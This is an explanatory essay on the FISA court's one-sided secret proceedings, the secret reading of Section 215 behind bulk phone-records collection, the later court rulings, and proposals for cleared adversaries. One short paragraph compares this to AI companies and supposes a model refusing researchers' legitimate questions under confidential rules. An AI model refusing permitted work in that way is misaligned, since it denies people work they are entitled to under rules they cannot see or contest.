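# Secret Law, the FISA Court and Cleared Adversarial Review

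## How the FISA court works and why it hears only the government

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, is a federal court in Washington that rules on US government requests to carry out surveillance for foreign intelligence. Congress created it in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). It sits in private, and in nearly every case the government is the only party before the judge. When the request is to tap one suspected spy's telephone, this resembles how any American judge issues a search warrant. It became a problem later, when the court also began to interpret public statutes in opinions that the public could not read. Such opinions are secret law, meaning binding rules, or binding readings of public rules, that the people they affect cannot see. Since 2015 the court has had a standing panel of outsiders with security clearances, known as amici,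 whom it can appoint to argue before it. Their record bears on the general problem of how anyone can argue against a secret rule without exposing it.

### Why Congress created the court

Until 1967, the Supreme Court did not treat a wiretap as a search, because nobody had to enter the target's property to install one. That year, in *Katz v. United States*, it held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, covers telephone calls. Police would now normally need a warrant to wiretap, which a judge issues after finding probable cause, or reasonable factual grounds to suspect a crime. In a footnote, the Court left open whether this requirement applied in national security cases.

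*What Went Wrong With the FISA Court* (Goitein and Patel 2015), a Brennan Center for Justice study, treats a 1972 Supreme Court case as the starting point for FISA. Three anti-war activists were charged with conspiring to destroy government property. The government argued that it could tap their phones without a warrant because it was protecting the nation from domestic subversion. The Court disagreed, reasoning that officials who enforce the law should not also decide when to use such intrusive means. But it expressly declined to rule on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. It also suggested, almost in passing, that Congress might send warrant applications in sensitive domestic cases to a specially designated court.

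Meanwhile, a Senate investigation led by Frank Church was uncovering what the agencies had done without judicial oversight. The CIA had opened about 200,000 letters over two decades. The National Security Agency (NSA) had copied Americans' international telegrams for about thirty years. The FBI had bugged Martin Luther King Jr. on "national security grounds", citing his association with suspected communists. FISA addressed both problems. It required the executive to get a judge's approval before most foreign-intelligence surveillance inside the United States. In return, the executive got a separate court, secrecy, and a legal test easier to meet than the one for criminal surveillance.

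### Who the judges are

The FISA court has eleven judges. Under *Title 50* of the United States Code, the Chief Justice of the United States chooses them from among serving federal district judges, who are the trial judges of the ordinary federal courts. They must come from at least seven judicial circuits, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington so that somebody is available in an emergency. Each serves for at most seven years and cannot be reappointed. The President nominated and the Senate confirmed them as district judges, but the Chief Justice appoints them to the FISA court without further approval. They serve part-time, with one judge on duty for a week before returning to an ordinary caseload.

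The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (the Court of Review) sits above the FISA court and has three judges, whom the Chief Justice picks from the district and appeals courts. Congress set it up to hear the government's appeals when the FISA court refused an application. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, it had no occasion to meet until 2002. When a court hears only the government, there is a losing party to appeal only if the court turns the government down. Congress has since let the Court of Review also hear companies that contest an order and decide questions of law that the FISA court refers to it.

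### An ordinary application

Suppose the FBI wants to tap the phone of a man in Chicago whom it suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service. Government lawyers draft an application, which the Attorney General must approve. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists what the application contains. It names or describes the target and gives, under oath, the facts behind the belief that he is an agent of a foreign power and that a foreign power or its agent is using the phone or is about to. It also describes the information the FBI wants, states how long the tap will last, and proposes "minimization" procedures, which are rules to limit what the government collects, keeps and shares about Americans.

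"Foreign power" includes foreign governments, international terrorist groups and some political organizations based abroad. The test for an agent of a foreign power is stricter if the target is a US citizen or permanent resident. The target's activities must then have some link to a crime, and the government cannot rely solely on speech or other conduct that the First Amendment protects. A senior official must also certify that gathering foreign intelligence is "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. Until 2001, the law required it to be "the purpose".

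According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's public account of its work, the government submits a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. Court staff do not reveal which judge will be on duty until the Friday before, so that nobody can time an application to reach a sympathetic one. A legal adviser on the court's staff reviews the draft, questions the government's lawyers (often by telephone) and writes the judge an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge may approve the application based on the written submission alone, ask for more facts, attach conditions, or hold a hearing with the Justice Department lawyer and a witness from the agency. A judge who intends to refuse an application usually tells the government, which can then revise or withdraw it.

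The judge makes a narrow decision about whether the facts give probable cause for the two beliefs and whether the minimization procedures satisfy the statute. The judge reviews the substance of the official's certificate about purpose only when the target is a US citizen or resident, and then only for clear error.

The court's review is more than a formality. It denied or substantially modified about a quarter of the 637 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches it received in 2023–2024, denying 29 in whole or in part and substantially modifying another 135. Statistics that count only final applications miss much of this, because by then the government has usually made the changes the judge wanted. But judges and their staff found these faults while working from the government's account of the facts, and nobody knows how many more a determined opponent would have found.

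### The analogy with a search warrant

The intelligence agencies' public explainer, *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, gives two reasons for hearing applications *ex parte* (with only one side present). The main one is that warning the target would defeat the purpose of tapping his phone, and the agencies point out that criminal courts handle wiretap warrants the same way. The other is that the papers are classified.

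In 1978 many legislators objected to the court hearing only the government. Article III of the Constitution confines federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", meaning real disputes, and bars them from giving abstract legal advice. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2021) quotes some of the objections. Representative George Danielson asked who would be the "counter-advocate" when the executive sought a warrant. Senator William Hathaway suggested designating someone to protect the rights of the person to be wiretapped, much as reformers were still proposing 35 years later.

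The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, admitted that the question was difficult but concluded that FISA was constitutional. It argued that opposing parties need not both be present as long as their interests in fact conflict. The government wants to listen, and the target would presumably object. Judges issue search warrants on the same basis, and the office acknowledged that it had to "rely heavily on the analogy to warrant proceedings". Federal courts accepted much the same reasoning when defendants challenged FISA in the 1980s.

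The best reply came from Laurence Silberman, then a law professor. He argued that the one-sided hearing for a search warrant is only the first stage of a process that usually ends in a trial, where the defendant can challenge the warrant with a lawyer's help. A FISA order usually leads to no trial. Congress partly addressed the objection by requiring the government to notify a defendant when it plans to use evidence from FISA surveillance in court. This gives some protection to the few people the government prosecutes. The rest will probably never learn of the surveillance, whereas the target of a criminal wiretap is notified after the order expires.

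A telephone or internet company that receives an order can also contest it, and occasionally one does. Yahoo did so in 2007 and lost, first in the FISA court and then in the Court of Review. A company whose name remains secret did so in 2022 and won in both. These cases show that the court can hear two opposing sides in secret. But a company argues for its own interests, which may differ from its customers' interests, and it sees only the demand the government makes of it.

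The analogy was imperfect but usable for single targets. The law was mostly settled, the dispute was about facts concerning one person, and a mistake harmed that person and whoever they were communicating with.

### From single targets to whole programmes

Two later statutes gave the court a different kind of work. The first was Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001 after the September 11 attacks. Before then, the FBI could use FISA to demand records only from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-rental firms, and it had to give specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 covered "any tangible thing" and required only that it be relevant to an authorized investigation. From 2006, the court secretly interpreted this to allow the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The court set a standard that the NSA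 had to meet before searching the records, but for years it let the agency decide whether each search met it.

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008 and which lapsed in June 2026, made this division of labour explicit. It allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad, with the help of American communications companies, without an order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains the procedure that replaced individual orders. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies, sent the court a written certification with several sets of rules. Targeting procedures governed how analysts chose whom to watch, minimization procedures governed how they handled what they collected, and querying procedures, added later, governed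 how they could search it.

The judge compared these documents with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. If they passed, the government could run the programme for up to a year and direct companies to assist. If they did not, the government had to correct the fault within 30 days or else stop, or not begin, the affected surveillance. The judge did not rule on individual targets. Americans could not be targets, but the government also collected their calls and emails with foreigners who were. According to Goitein and Patel, the government acquired about 250 million internet communications under Section 702 in a single year.

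This process bears little resemblance to getting a warrant. No police force asks a judge for permission to conduct an unlimited number of searches over the coming year under rules it wrote itself. If a judge misjudges the evidence about the man in Chicago, the error mostly affects him alone, but a misreading of the statute affects every search in the programme and is likely to carry over into the next year's approval. Nobody is there to appeal that misreading, because the government is the only party and it has just won.

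James Robertson, a retired federal judge who sat on the FISA court from 2002 to 2005, told a federal privacy board that the 2008 law had made the court "something like an administrative agency", whose job was to draw up and approve rules that other people would apply (Abramson, 2013, *Former FISA Judge Questions Court's Approval Of Surveillance*, National Public Radio). An ordinary agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, generally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and defend the final version if someone sues. The FISA court took none of these steps, even though the rules it approved affected far more people than most regulations do.

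Robertson had left the court before Section 702 existed, so this criticism was of the statute and did not come from experience of applying it. It was also limited, since Robertson thought the one-sided process worked well for individual warrants and, according to CBS News' *Former judge admits flaws with secret FISA court*, rejected the charge that the judges were rubber stamps. The complaint was that a judge "needs to hear both sides of a case". Steven Bradbury, a Justice Department lawyer under George W. Bush, answered that before 1978 presidents had conducted such surveillance without court approval. That is true and a good argument for having the court, but it does not settle whether the court should hear only one side.

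The court's own results are better evidence for the defence. It found Section 702 applications deficient on three occasions. On one of these, in 2011, it ruled that part of the NSA's collection violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, an overview by a privacy advocacy group. So judges could find serious faults without an opponent to point them out. The courts have also not accepted Goitein and Patel's argument that one-sided review of a whole programme is unconstitutional. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that the FISA court decides a case or controversy when it rules on a Section 702 application, and the Supreme Court declined to take up the matter. But a constitutional procedure can still be a poor way to find out what a statute means, and this more practical worry led to the amici.

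### Clearance and the friend of the court

In an ordinary court, an *amicus curiae* (Latin for "friend of the court") is someone who is not a party to a case but offers the judge arguments or information. Typically, a trade association or civil liberties group asks to file a brief in an appeal that will affect its members. It does not control the case and cannot appeal the result. This normally matters little, because the two parties make the main arguments and the amicus adds to them. Occasionally a court appoints an amicus to defend a position that neither party will defend, which is the closest ordinary equivalent to what the FISA court needs.

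Secrecy makes it hard for outside lawyers to take part in the court's cases. Nobody can volunteer to help with a case without knowing that it exists. The papers are also classified, meaning officials have judged that their release would damage national security. To read them, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants or denies after a background investigation. Even a cleared person may see only the material needed for the work in hand. The judges themselves go through an updated background check before they join the court. Because the government controls clearances, the executive branch, which is asking for the surveillance, also has a large say in which outside lawyers may read the request.

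Before 2015, the FISA court could invite an amicus but rarely did, and it had to arrange clearance case by case. The 2015 USA FREEDOM Act required the presiding judges of the FISA court and its court of review to designate at least five people in advance, all eligible to see classified material. These amici still have no client; they assist the court, where appropriate by arguing for privacy and civil liberties. The person under surveillance doesn't choose the amicus or know that there is one.

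AI companies face a similar problem. They decide what hazardous knowledge their models should withhold, and they keep some of the rules confidential because publishing them could help a wrongdoer. When a model refuses researchers' legitimate questions under one of these rules, the researchers cannot read it, which raises the question of whether a cleared outsider could argue their side.

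## What goes wrong when the interpretation of a law is secret

Critics of secret law generally accept that intelligence agencies have to keep some things secret, such as the facts and methods of an operation or an order against a particular person or company. They object when a government hides what it takes a public statute to mean, which is easy to confuse with the other two kinds of secrecy.

In the case of the suspected agent in Chicago, the location of the FBI's microphone is a fact about an operation, and the judge's permission to tap his phone is an individual order. The microphone and the tap become useless if he learns about them. But suppose the judge also had to decide whether anyone who works for a foreign government's television station counts as an "agent of a foreign power". That decision would apply to every employee of every such station, so it would be part of the law, even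 though it was in the same classified file as the microphone's location.

### Telling the law from the operation

In May 2011 Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a way to separate legal interpretation from operational detail. Their amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *PATRIOT Sunsets Extension Act of 2011* (2011), would have made the Attorney General publish the government's official reading of FISA in full, without describing "specific intelligence collection programs or activities". The same separation can serve as a test of whether a ruling contains law. Every target, source, company and technique is removed from the ruling, and if an official could still learn from what remains what the statute permits in the next case, it is law. "Records are relevant if investigators need the whole set in order to search it" passes this test,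 but "The FBI may tap this number until March" does not.

The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had earlier heard Judge Robertson's criticism of the 2008 law, concluded in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) that the government should not run a continuing programme that affects Americans' rights on an interpretation "not apparent from a natural reading of the text". The harm from a secret interpretation grows as it moves further from what the words seem to mean. If a judge secretly decides that "telephone" includes mobile phones, for example, the public has lost very little.

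A weakness of the test is that some interpretations reveal the operations they permit. Anyone who learns that a court lets the NSA collect phone records in bulk will guess that the NSA is doing so. The secret interpretation of Section 215 had this problem, so the critics' favourite example is also a hard case for them.

### How all phone records became relevant

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in late 2001, on the President's authority alone. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. By early 2006, government lawyers looking for a statute to support the programme had settled on Section 215, which Congress was then publicly debating how to renew. In March, Congress added a requirement that the government show "reasonable grounds to believe" that the records it wanted were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than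 a threat assessment)". A threat assessment is a preliminary inquiry that FBI agents can open without any particular facts to justify it. Nobody mentioned in the public debate that the executive branch planned to use the section to collect records of the whole country's calls.

In a legal memorandum filed with the FISA court on May 23, 2006, the government argued roughly as follows. Terrorists use telephones, so the records of their calls are among billions of others, but nobody can know in advance which ones they are. When an analyst later obtains a suspect's number, he can trace the suspect's past contacts, and their contacts, only if somebody has kept everyone's old records. The method therefore needs the full set, and since the method serves terrorism investigations, the full set is relevant to them.

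The lawyers admitted that a substantial portion of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists. They relied heavily on a 2004 decision in which the FISA court had accepted a similar argument for internet metadata, which is data about messages rather than their contents. They also asked the court to defer to the executive's judgement about which information might matter.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board went through the memorandum and listed what was missing:

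- The 2004 programme took records only from channels that were relatively likely to carry messages of interest. The lawyers did not discuss whether this weakened the comparison.
- Section 215 provides for the FBI to receive the records. Under this programme they would go to the NSA.
- The government wanted companies to hand over new records every day for 90 days. The lawyers pointed to nothing in Section 215 that allowed a court to order the delivery of records that did not yet exist.
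- Another statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, forbids phone companies to give customer records to the government except in listed circumstances. A Section 215 order is not on the list. The government raised this with the court only in late 2008.

The board found no bad faith in any of this. Lawyers who write for one side tend to leave out the other side's best points, and in an ordinary case this does little harm because an opponent raises them.

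Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order on May 24, the day after the filing date. Most of its ten pages covered how the NSA had to store and search the records. Analysts could search only for numbers with a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism, and the NSA had to destroy the records after five years. Howard recited the findings the statute required, including relevance, but wrote no opinion to explain them. The court then renewed the programme about every 90 days.

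The one-sided process also let through a factual error. In January 2009 Justice Department officials learned that an NSA system had been automatically checking incoming records against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had passed the suspicion test. Several officials had described the programme incorrectly to the court in sworn statements. The department promptly reported the problem. An outside lawyer who argued only about the word "relevant" would not have found the error, because finding it would have required questioning the people who ran the system.

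### The opinion of 2013

On June 5, 2013 the *Guardian* published a FISA court order to the phone company Verizon, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. Later that summer Judge Claire Eagan wrote the first opinion explaining why the court allowed the bulk collection of phone records, seven years after the programme began. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), Eagan found that the Fourth Amendment did not bar the collection. The Supreme Court had held in 1979 that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give them to the phone company, and Eagan thought that collecting many people's records at once made no difference. Eagan then compared Section 215 with the statute that prosecutors use to get phone records in criminal cases. Prosecutors must offer "specific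 and articulable facts" and show that the records are both relevant and material. Section 215 contains neither requirement. Eagan reasoned that Congress evidently knew how to write the stricter test and chose not to include it in Section 215.

Congress had also left "relevant" undefined, so Eagan gave it its ordinary meaning, having some bearing on the investigation. The government had to show only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant. Eagan then quoted the memorandum and adopted its 2006 argument that the whole production was relevant "out of necessity", because terrorists' calls were somewhere in the records and analysts could find them only after collecting everything.

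Eagan acknowledged that this was a low threshold but argued that Congress had balanced it with other protections. The court had to approve rules on how the NSA handled the records, and a company could challenge an order, though none had ever done so under Section 215. Congress had also renewed the section in 2011 without changing its substance, and courts usually presume that legislators who re-enact a statute know and accept how judges have read it.

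Eagan's opinion is respectable, because judges often compare neighbouring statutes and the difference in wording is real. But she did not explain why the NSA could receive the records when the statute named the FBI, or how a court could order a company to deliver records it had not yet created.

### The same words in an open court

About a week after the leak, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the programme.

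Judge Gerard Lynch, writing for a three-judge panel, agreed with much of the government's case. Relevance is a generous standard, and Congress had borrowed it from the grand jury, which can demand a wide range of records while investigating a possible crime. But records have to be relevant to something, and the statute specified "an authorized investigation". The government had listed terrorist groups in its applications and declared the records relevant to its investigations of all of them, without identifying a particular investigation. Lynch wrote that the government was in effect treating its whole counterterrorism effort as a single enormous investigation.

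The exclusion of threat assessments made this harder to accept. Congress had evidently wanted to stop the FBI from using Section 215 before it had something definite to investigate. Storing everyone's records in case they became useful was even further from a definite investigation than a threat assessment was.

The government cited the broadest subpoenas it could find. In one, a grand jury demanded more than two years of money order applications above $1,000 from Western Union's main agent in Kansas City. In another, investigators demanded at least seven years of a doctor's patient files. Both demands were huge, but each had a subject and an end date. The Second Circuit had once ruled that a demand for the contents of three filing cabinets was too broad.

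Lynch also rejected the argument from necessity. If records become relevant because a search method requires them, every improvement in the method makes more records relevant. The government could use the same reasoning to collect everyone's financial and medical records. Congress could authorize such a programme, but the court expected it to do so explicitly.

Eagan had asked whether the full set of records would help investigators, while Lynch asked which investigation the records belonged to. Much of their disagreement follows from this choice of question. The government had no reason to raise Lynch's question with Judge Howard in 2006.

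### How much credit the adversary deserves

Lynch suggested in a footnote that hearing two sides might explain, "at least in part", why the appeals court and the FISA court reached different conclusions. Judge Robert Sack, who wrote separately, also thought it had made some difference. He drew a comparison with the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Murray Gurfein showed the newspaper little sympathy in open court. In the closed hearing that followed, its lawyers pressed the government's first witness on exactly which passages would do harm, and why. Gurfein began to change his mind and eventually ruled for the *Times*.

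This is encouraging for anyone who wants an adversary in a secret court, because the argument that mattered took place in secret. But the newspaper's lawyers had a client and already had the documents.

The main difficulty with crediting adversarial argument for the result in *Clapper* is that the trial judge in the same lawsuit, William Pauley, heard both sides argue in public and upheld the programme in December 2013. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*, he disagreed with Judge Richard Leon, who had ruled against the programme in Washington 11 days earlier.

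Publicity did not change the FISA court's position either. In October 2013 Judge Mary McLaughlin reviewed the question independently and adopted Eagan's analysis, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Another judge on the court adopted it in 2014. By then the objections were easy to find in print, but nobody had to answer them before the court.

Other things had changed between 2006 and 2015. The appeals judges had almost two years of public debate to draw on, and the privacy board's report, which they quoted at length. They also took less of a risk, because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks and they declined to order an immediate halt while Congress decided what to do. To rule the same way in 2006, less than five years after September 11, Judge Howard would have had to refuse a programme that the government described as a way to find terrorists inside the country.

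It is also not certain that the FISA court misread the statute. A majority of the privacy board thought it had, for reasons close to the Second Circuit's, but two of the five members did not. The Supreme Court never decided the question, and it turned away a direct challenge to the Verizon order in November 2013, as Kincaid (2014) recounts. Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015 and, as Patel and Koreh note, let the authority for its narrower successor lapse in 2020.

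The FISA court approved the programme without a written answer to several serious objections, and there is no sign that anyone had raised them. An opposing lawyer in 2006 might well have lost, but Judge Howard would have had to consider why the NSA was receiving records meant for the FBI, and would probably have written something down.

### The case against secret law

Wyden had known about the secret reading for some time before the leak but could not say what it was. In a Senate speech on May 26, 2011, reproduced in *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2011), he said it was "almost as if there are two Patriot Acts", and that many members of Congress had not read the one that mattered. He predicted that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out. Wyden spoke only of the executive branch, so listeners could not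 learn from the speech that a court had approved the reading. Two years later, when the programme was public, he could call the reading a secret interpretation from a secret court.

Wyden's speech relied largely on history. In the decades after 1947, CIA officials found "gray areas" in a statute that barred the agency from internal security work, and the agency built files on more than 10,000 Americans. After September 11, officials secretly reinterpreted surveillance law to allow wiretaps without warrants. Each time, the secret came out and the agencies lost public trust that they needed for their work. Wyden argued that a small group working without criticism will tend to drift beyond what the public would accept. These cases ended badly and became known, so they cannot show how often secret interpretations are sensible, but they do suggest that officials should not count on keeping them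 secret.

Legislators could do little about the problem in the meantime. Senators could get a classified briefing, but many had no staff cleared to attend, and Senate rules forbade discussing it on the floor. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2011), Wyden and Udall's amendment never came to a vote. That October, the ACLU sued for records of how the government interpreted Section 215, as described in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. FBI*.

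Legal scholars have since argued that the problem is much wider than one statute. Dakota Rudesill's *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) finds secret law in all three branches of government, including classified annexes to congressional reports. Rudesill accepts that some of it may be unavoidable, but argues that secret law is harder to justify under the Constitution than secret facts. His proposed rules would always give public law priority over secret law and would forbid secret criminal law. Elizabeth Goitein's *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016) draws a similar conclusion about the executive branch, where the Justice Department's classified legal opinions can bind officials much as a court ruling would. Goitein wants a far higher standard for withholding a rule than for withholding a fact.

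In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. In one, he writes a code, keeps it secret, and decides his subjects' cases by it. Fuller thought a ruler who did this consistently had failed to make law at all, because law guides people by giving them rules they can follow. He added that publication lets people criticize the rules and check whether officials obey them.

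The point about guidance does not fit surveillance law well. Section 215 imposed no duties on telephone users, so they could not break it by accident. Christopher Kutz's *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009) deals better with rules addressed to officials. Kutz argues that citizens need to see such rules because the state acts in their name, and they cannot know what sort of state they belong to if its rules are hidden. On this view, secret law would be objectionable even if it never took anyone by surprise.

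People who know about surveillance can also take steps to protect their privacy. The Second Circuit observed that a single call to a hotline can reveal that someone is a victim of rape or is thinking about suicide. A person who knew that the government kept records of such calls might have used another phone or gone in person. A defender of secrecy could rightly point out that people who know about surveillance may be afraid to call at all, while those who don't know will carry on as before, but they do so because somebody else has made the choice for them.

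### The case for the defence

The government's supporters had three main answers, the first of which was that Congress knew. Before the 2011 renewal, the executive branch sent the two intelligence committees a paper disclosing that the orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls" that the companies handled. Letters sent with the paper indicated that every member of Congress could read it. Eagan relied on those letters in her Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinion. She concluded that each member had known about the programme or had had the chance to know, and that she did not need to ask how many had taken that chance.

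The Second Circuit described the facts differently. In 2010, members of Congress could read a similar paper only in a secure room, for a limited time and without their staff. In 2011, the Senate committee shared the new paper with other senators, but the House committee did not share it outside the committee. Representatives first elected in November 2010 who did not sit on that committee therefore had no chance to read either version. This is a clearer example of one-sided error than the argument about relevance, because it concerns facts rather than statutory interpretation. An opponent could have corrected the error by asking the House committee a few questions.

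When judges presume that Congress has accepted a published interpretation, they assume that people who disliked it could have complained to their representatives. Even a perfect classified briefing would not have met that assumption, because it would have informed the representatives but not the people who would complain.

Supporters also pointed out that the FISA court had renewed the programme dozens of times, with many different judges taking part. That carries some weight, but a judge who renews an existing order has less reason to start again from the text of the law than one who sees the question for the first time, and until 2013 the court had written no opinion on relevance that could be tested. Former FISA court judges told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that they were comfortable hearing only from the government on individual requests, but would decide much better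 if they heard opposing views on new programmes.

The remaining argument for secrecy is that adversaries can adapt to what a government publishes. Eagan quoted the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, as saying that the recent leaks had done "significant and irreversible damage" to the country. Alexander was speaking of the disclosures in general, which included a good deal about methods, so his remark is weak evidence about the harm from publishing one interpretation. Wyden had already answered the broader argument in 2011, when he said that if keeping the law from enemies were a good enough reason for secrecy, Congress should have kept FISA itself secret from the KGB in 1978.

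That answer is right about law in general, but it overlooks a risk in the case of Section 215. If the interpretation had been published, terrorists would have learned that the NSA was probably keeping a record of their calls, and some might have stopped using phones. The board's findings suggest the loss would have been small. It could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. But officials in 2006 did not have that finding, and another programme might be more valuable.

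The law could at least be separated from the operation. In September 2013, after a declassification review, the court published Eagan's opinion with some passages blacked out but almost all of the legal reasoning readable. Publishing it was much easier because the programme's existence was already public. The board similarly warned about drawing lessons from the government's other releases after Snowden, since nearly all of them concerned programmes that had already leaked.

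### Error and lack of notice

Critics make two complaints, which call for different remedies. The first is that a court that hears only the government will make mistakes, such as missing objections, accepting a weak analogy or relying on a briefing that did not happen as described. An adversary who can see the papers and knows enough to question them can catch such mistakes even if the argument stays secret. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, told senators that the FISA court still hears only the government in too many cases. More frequent use of amici would address that complaint.

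The other complaint is that people get no notice of the rule, so they cannot adjust to it, challenge it or vote against those who support it. Having a cleared lawyer argue the other side in secret does not solve this. If one had appeared before Judge Howard in 2006, raised every point on the board's list and lost, the judge's reasoning would have been better, but a telephone customer reading Section 215 would have been just as misled. Even if the lawyer had won, the customer would not have known that the question had been argued.

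A correct interpretation can still be secret law, and publishing a bad one does not improve it. But publication tends to bring adversaries. Within about a week of the *Guardian* printing the Verizon order, the ACLU filed a case that it could not have brought while the order was secret. Adversarial review does not by itself lead to publication. A cleared adversary can urge the court to publish its interpretation, but the public learns nothing from the argument until someone with the power to release the interpretation agrees to do so.

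## Choosing the form of adversary

In August 2013, two months after the Verizon order leaked, President Obama proposed that an adversary should challenge the government before the FISA court in appropriate cases. Some former officials thought the court already had enough lawyers, but most of the argument over the next two years was about what kind of adversary the court should have, who would decide when one appeared, and whether the adversary could appeal.

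### An office or a panel

Chin (2021), in *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, sorts the bills of those years into two main groups. Some would have created a permanent advocate with a duty to argue for privacy and civil liberties, while others would have made it easier for judges to call in an amicus when they wanted one.

The most ambitious version was the USA FREEDOM Act as introduced in the House in October 2013. It would have set up an office of the special advocate inside the judicial branch. Britain and Canada also have special advocates, but theirs represent a particular excluded person. The American advocate would have received every application and decision in full, and could have asked to take part in any case. Once admitted, the advocate would have been a party, able to ask the judge to reconsider, appeal to the Court of Review and ask the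 Supreme Court to hear the case.

The main argument for a permanent office is that judges may not notice when they need help. Steve Vladeck, a law professor who became one of the proposal's chief defenders, pointed out in Lawfare's *Judge Bates and a FISA "Special Advocate"* that the FISA court could already appoint amici, but there was no sign it had done so for the phone records programme. According to Chin, the FISA courts used this power only once before 2013, in 2002, when the Court of Review took outside briefs in its first case.

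A permanent advocate would also remember earlier cases. A lawyer who had worked on the 2004 internet metadata case would probably have noticed in 2006 how the phone records programme differed from it, while a newcomer would have had to find the earlier decision first.

According to Benton, the Constitution Project, a legal policy group, wanted the advocate to have an unconditional right to take part whenever the government sought authority for surveillance that did not name individuals. A review group that Obama appointed also recommended a permanent advocate, but conceded that the advocate might have "relatively little to do", since few applications raised new legal questions.

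The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the more modest design in October 2013. Judges would have a pool of amici with security clearances and would decide when to call one, what to ask and which documents to share. This was cheaper than a new office and raised fewer constitutional doubts. But a judge who sees nothing difficult in an application has no reason to call an amicus.

### Government lawyers and companies

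Orin Kerr, another law professor, suggested using lawyers the government already employed. He proposed giving the section of the Justice Department's National Security Division that oversees intelligence work a right to oppose any application. According to *Making FISC More Adversarial* (Vladeck, 2013), a motion from these lawyers would start a contested case ending in a ruling. They would already have clearances and know how the surveillance worked, so they could start quickly and no secrets would leave the government.

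But these lawyers would be asking a judge to reject an application that their boss, the Attorney General, had signed. Civil service rules could protect their jobs, but the lawyers would still care about their next promotion.

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, doubted that another internal check would add much. In testimony quoted in *Introducing a Public Advocate into the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act's Courts* (Nolan, Thompson and Chu, 2013), he told senators that perhaps a dozen offices already thought it was their job to restrain the use of FISA. *Defriending FISA* (Vladeck, 2013) reports that Carrie Cordero, a former Justice Department lawyer, also argued that the system had plenty of lawyers and oversight. But all this checking had not produced a written answer to the objections to bulk collection. An office that checks whether an application is accurate and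 complete may never consider whether the government has misread the statute.

The remaining option was to rely on the companies that receive orders. Congress had let them contest business records orders since 2006 and surveillance directives since 2007. A company has a genuine dispute with the government, chooses its own lawyer and has a clear right to appeal. It also knows its network, so it can correct the government about what an order would require in practice. But companies rarely fought orders, and making challenges cheaper would not have given companies the same interest in privacy as their customers.

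### Sweden's privacy representative

Sweden already had a permanent outsider in a secret surveillance court. Since 2009 its Foreign Intelligence Court has ruled on requests from the National Defence Radio Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency, to intercept communications that cross the border. A privacy protection representative attends the hearings, sees the case papers and may comment. The government appoints the representative, who must be a lawyer or a current or former judge, for a four-year term. The court may go ahead without the representative only if waiting would seriously harm the purpose of the request.

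The Swedish representative protects the interests of individuals in general, has no client, and cannot appeal. Sweden chose to have the representative always attend but gave that person less power than the House bill would have given an American advocate.

The European Court of Human Rights examined the system in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021). It found that Sweden had violated the right to privacy because of gaps in other parts of the system, including the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners and the lack of effective review afterwards. The judgment is not evidence that the representative changes many decisions, since the hearings are closed and outsiders cannot compare the Swedish court's rulings with what it would have decided without the representative.

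Sweden shows that a secret court can work with an outsider routinely present. The comparison is closest for large programmes, because a Swedish permit can cover categories of search terms for months at a time. It is less useful for judging whether an advocate could keep up with a week of individual wiretap applications in Washington.

### Judge Bates and the duty of candour

The most influential opponent of an independent advocate was John Bates, a former presiding judge of the FISA court who was then running the administrative office of the federal courts. In January 2014 he sent Congress detailed comments, written after consulting current and former judges of both FISA courts (Bates 2014). He accepted that an outside voice could help in a few cases, as long as the judge decided when to hear it, but he objected to a full-time advocate who could enter cases at will.

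He argued that such an advocate was unnecessary in most cases, which depended on facts about one target. It would be odd to give a suspected foreign agent more protection at this stage than an ordinary American gets when the police apply for a search warrant. The advocate also would not make the hearing truly adversarial, because the advocate would have no client and could not interview the target or the target's friends.

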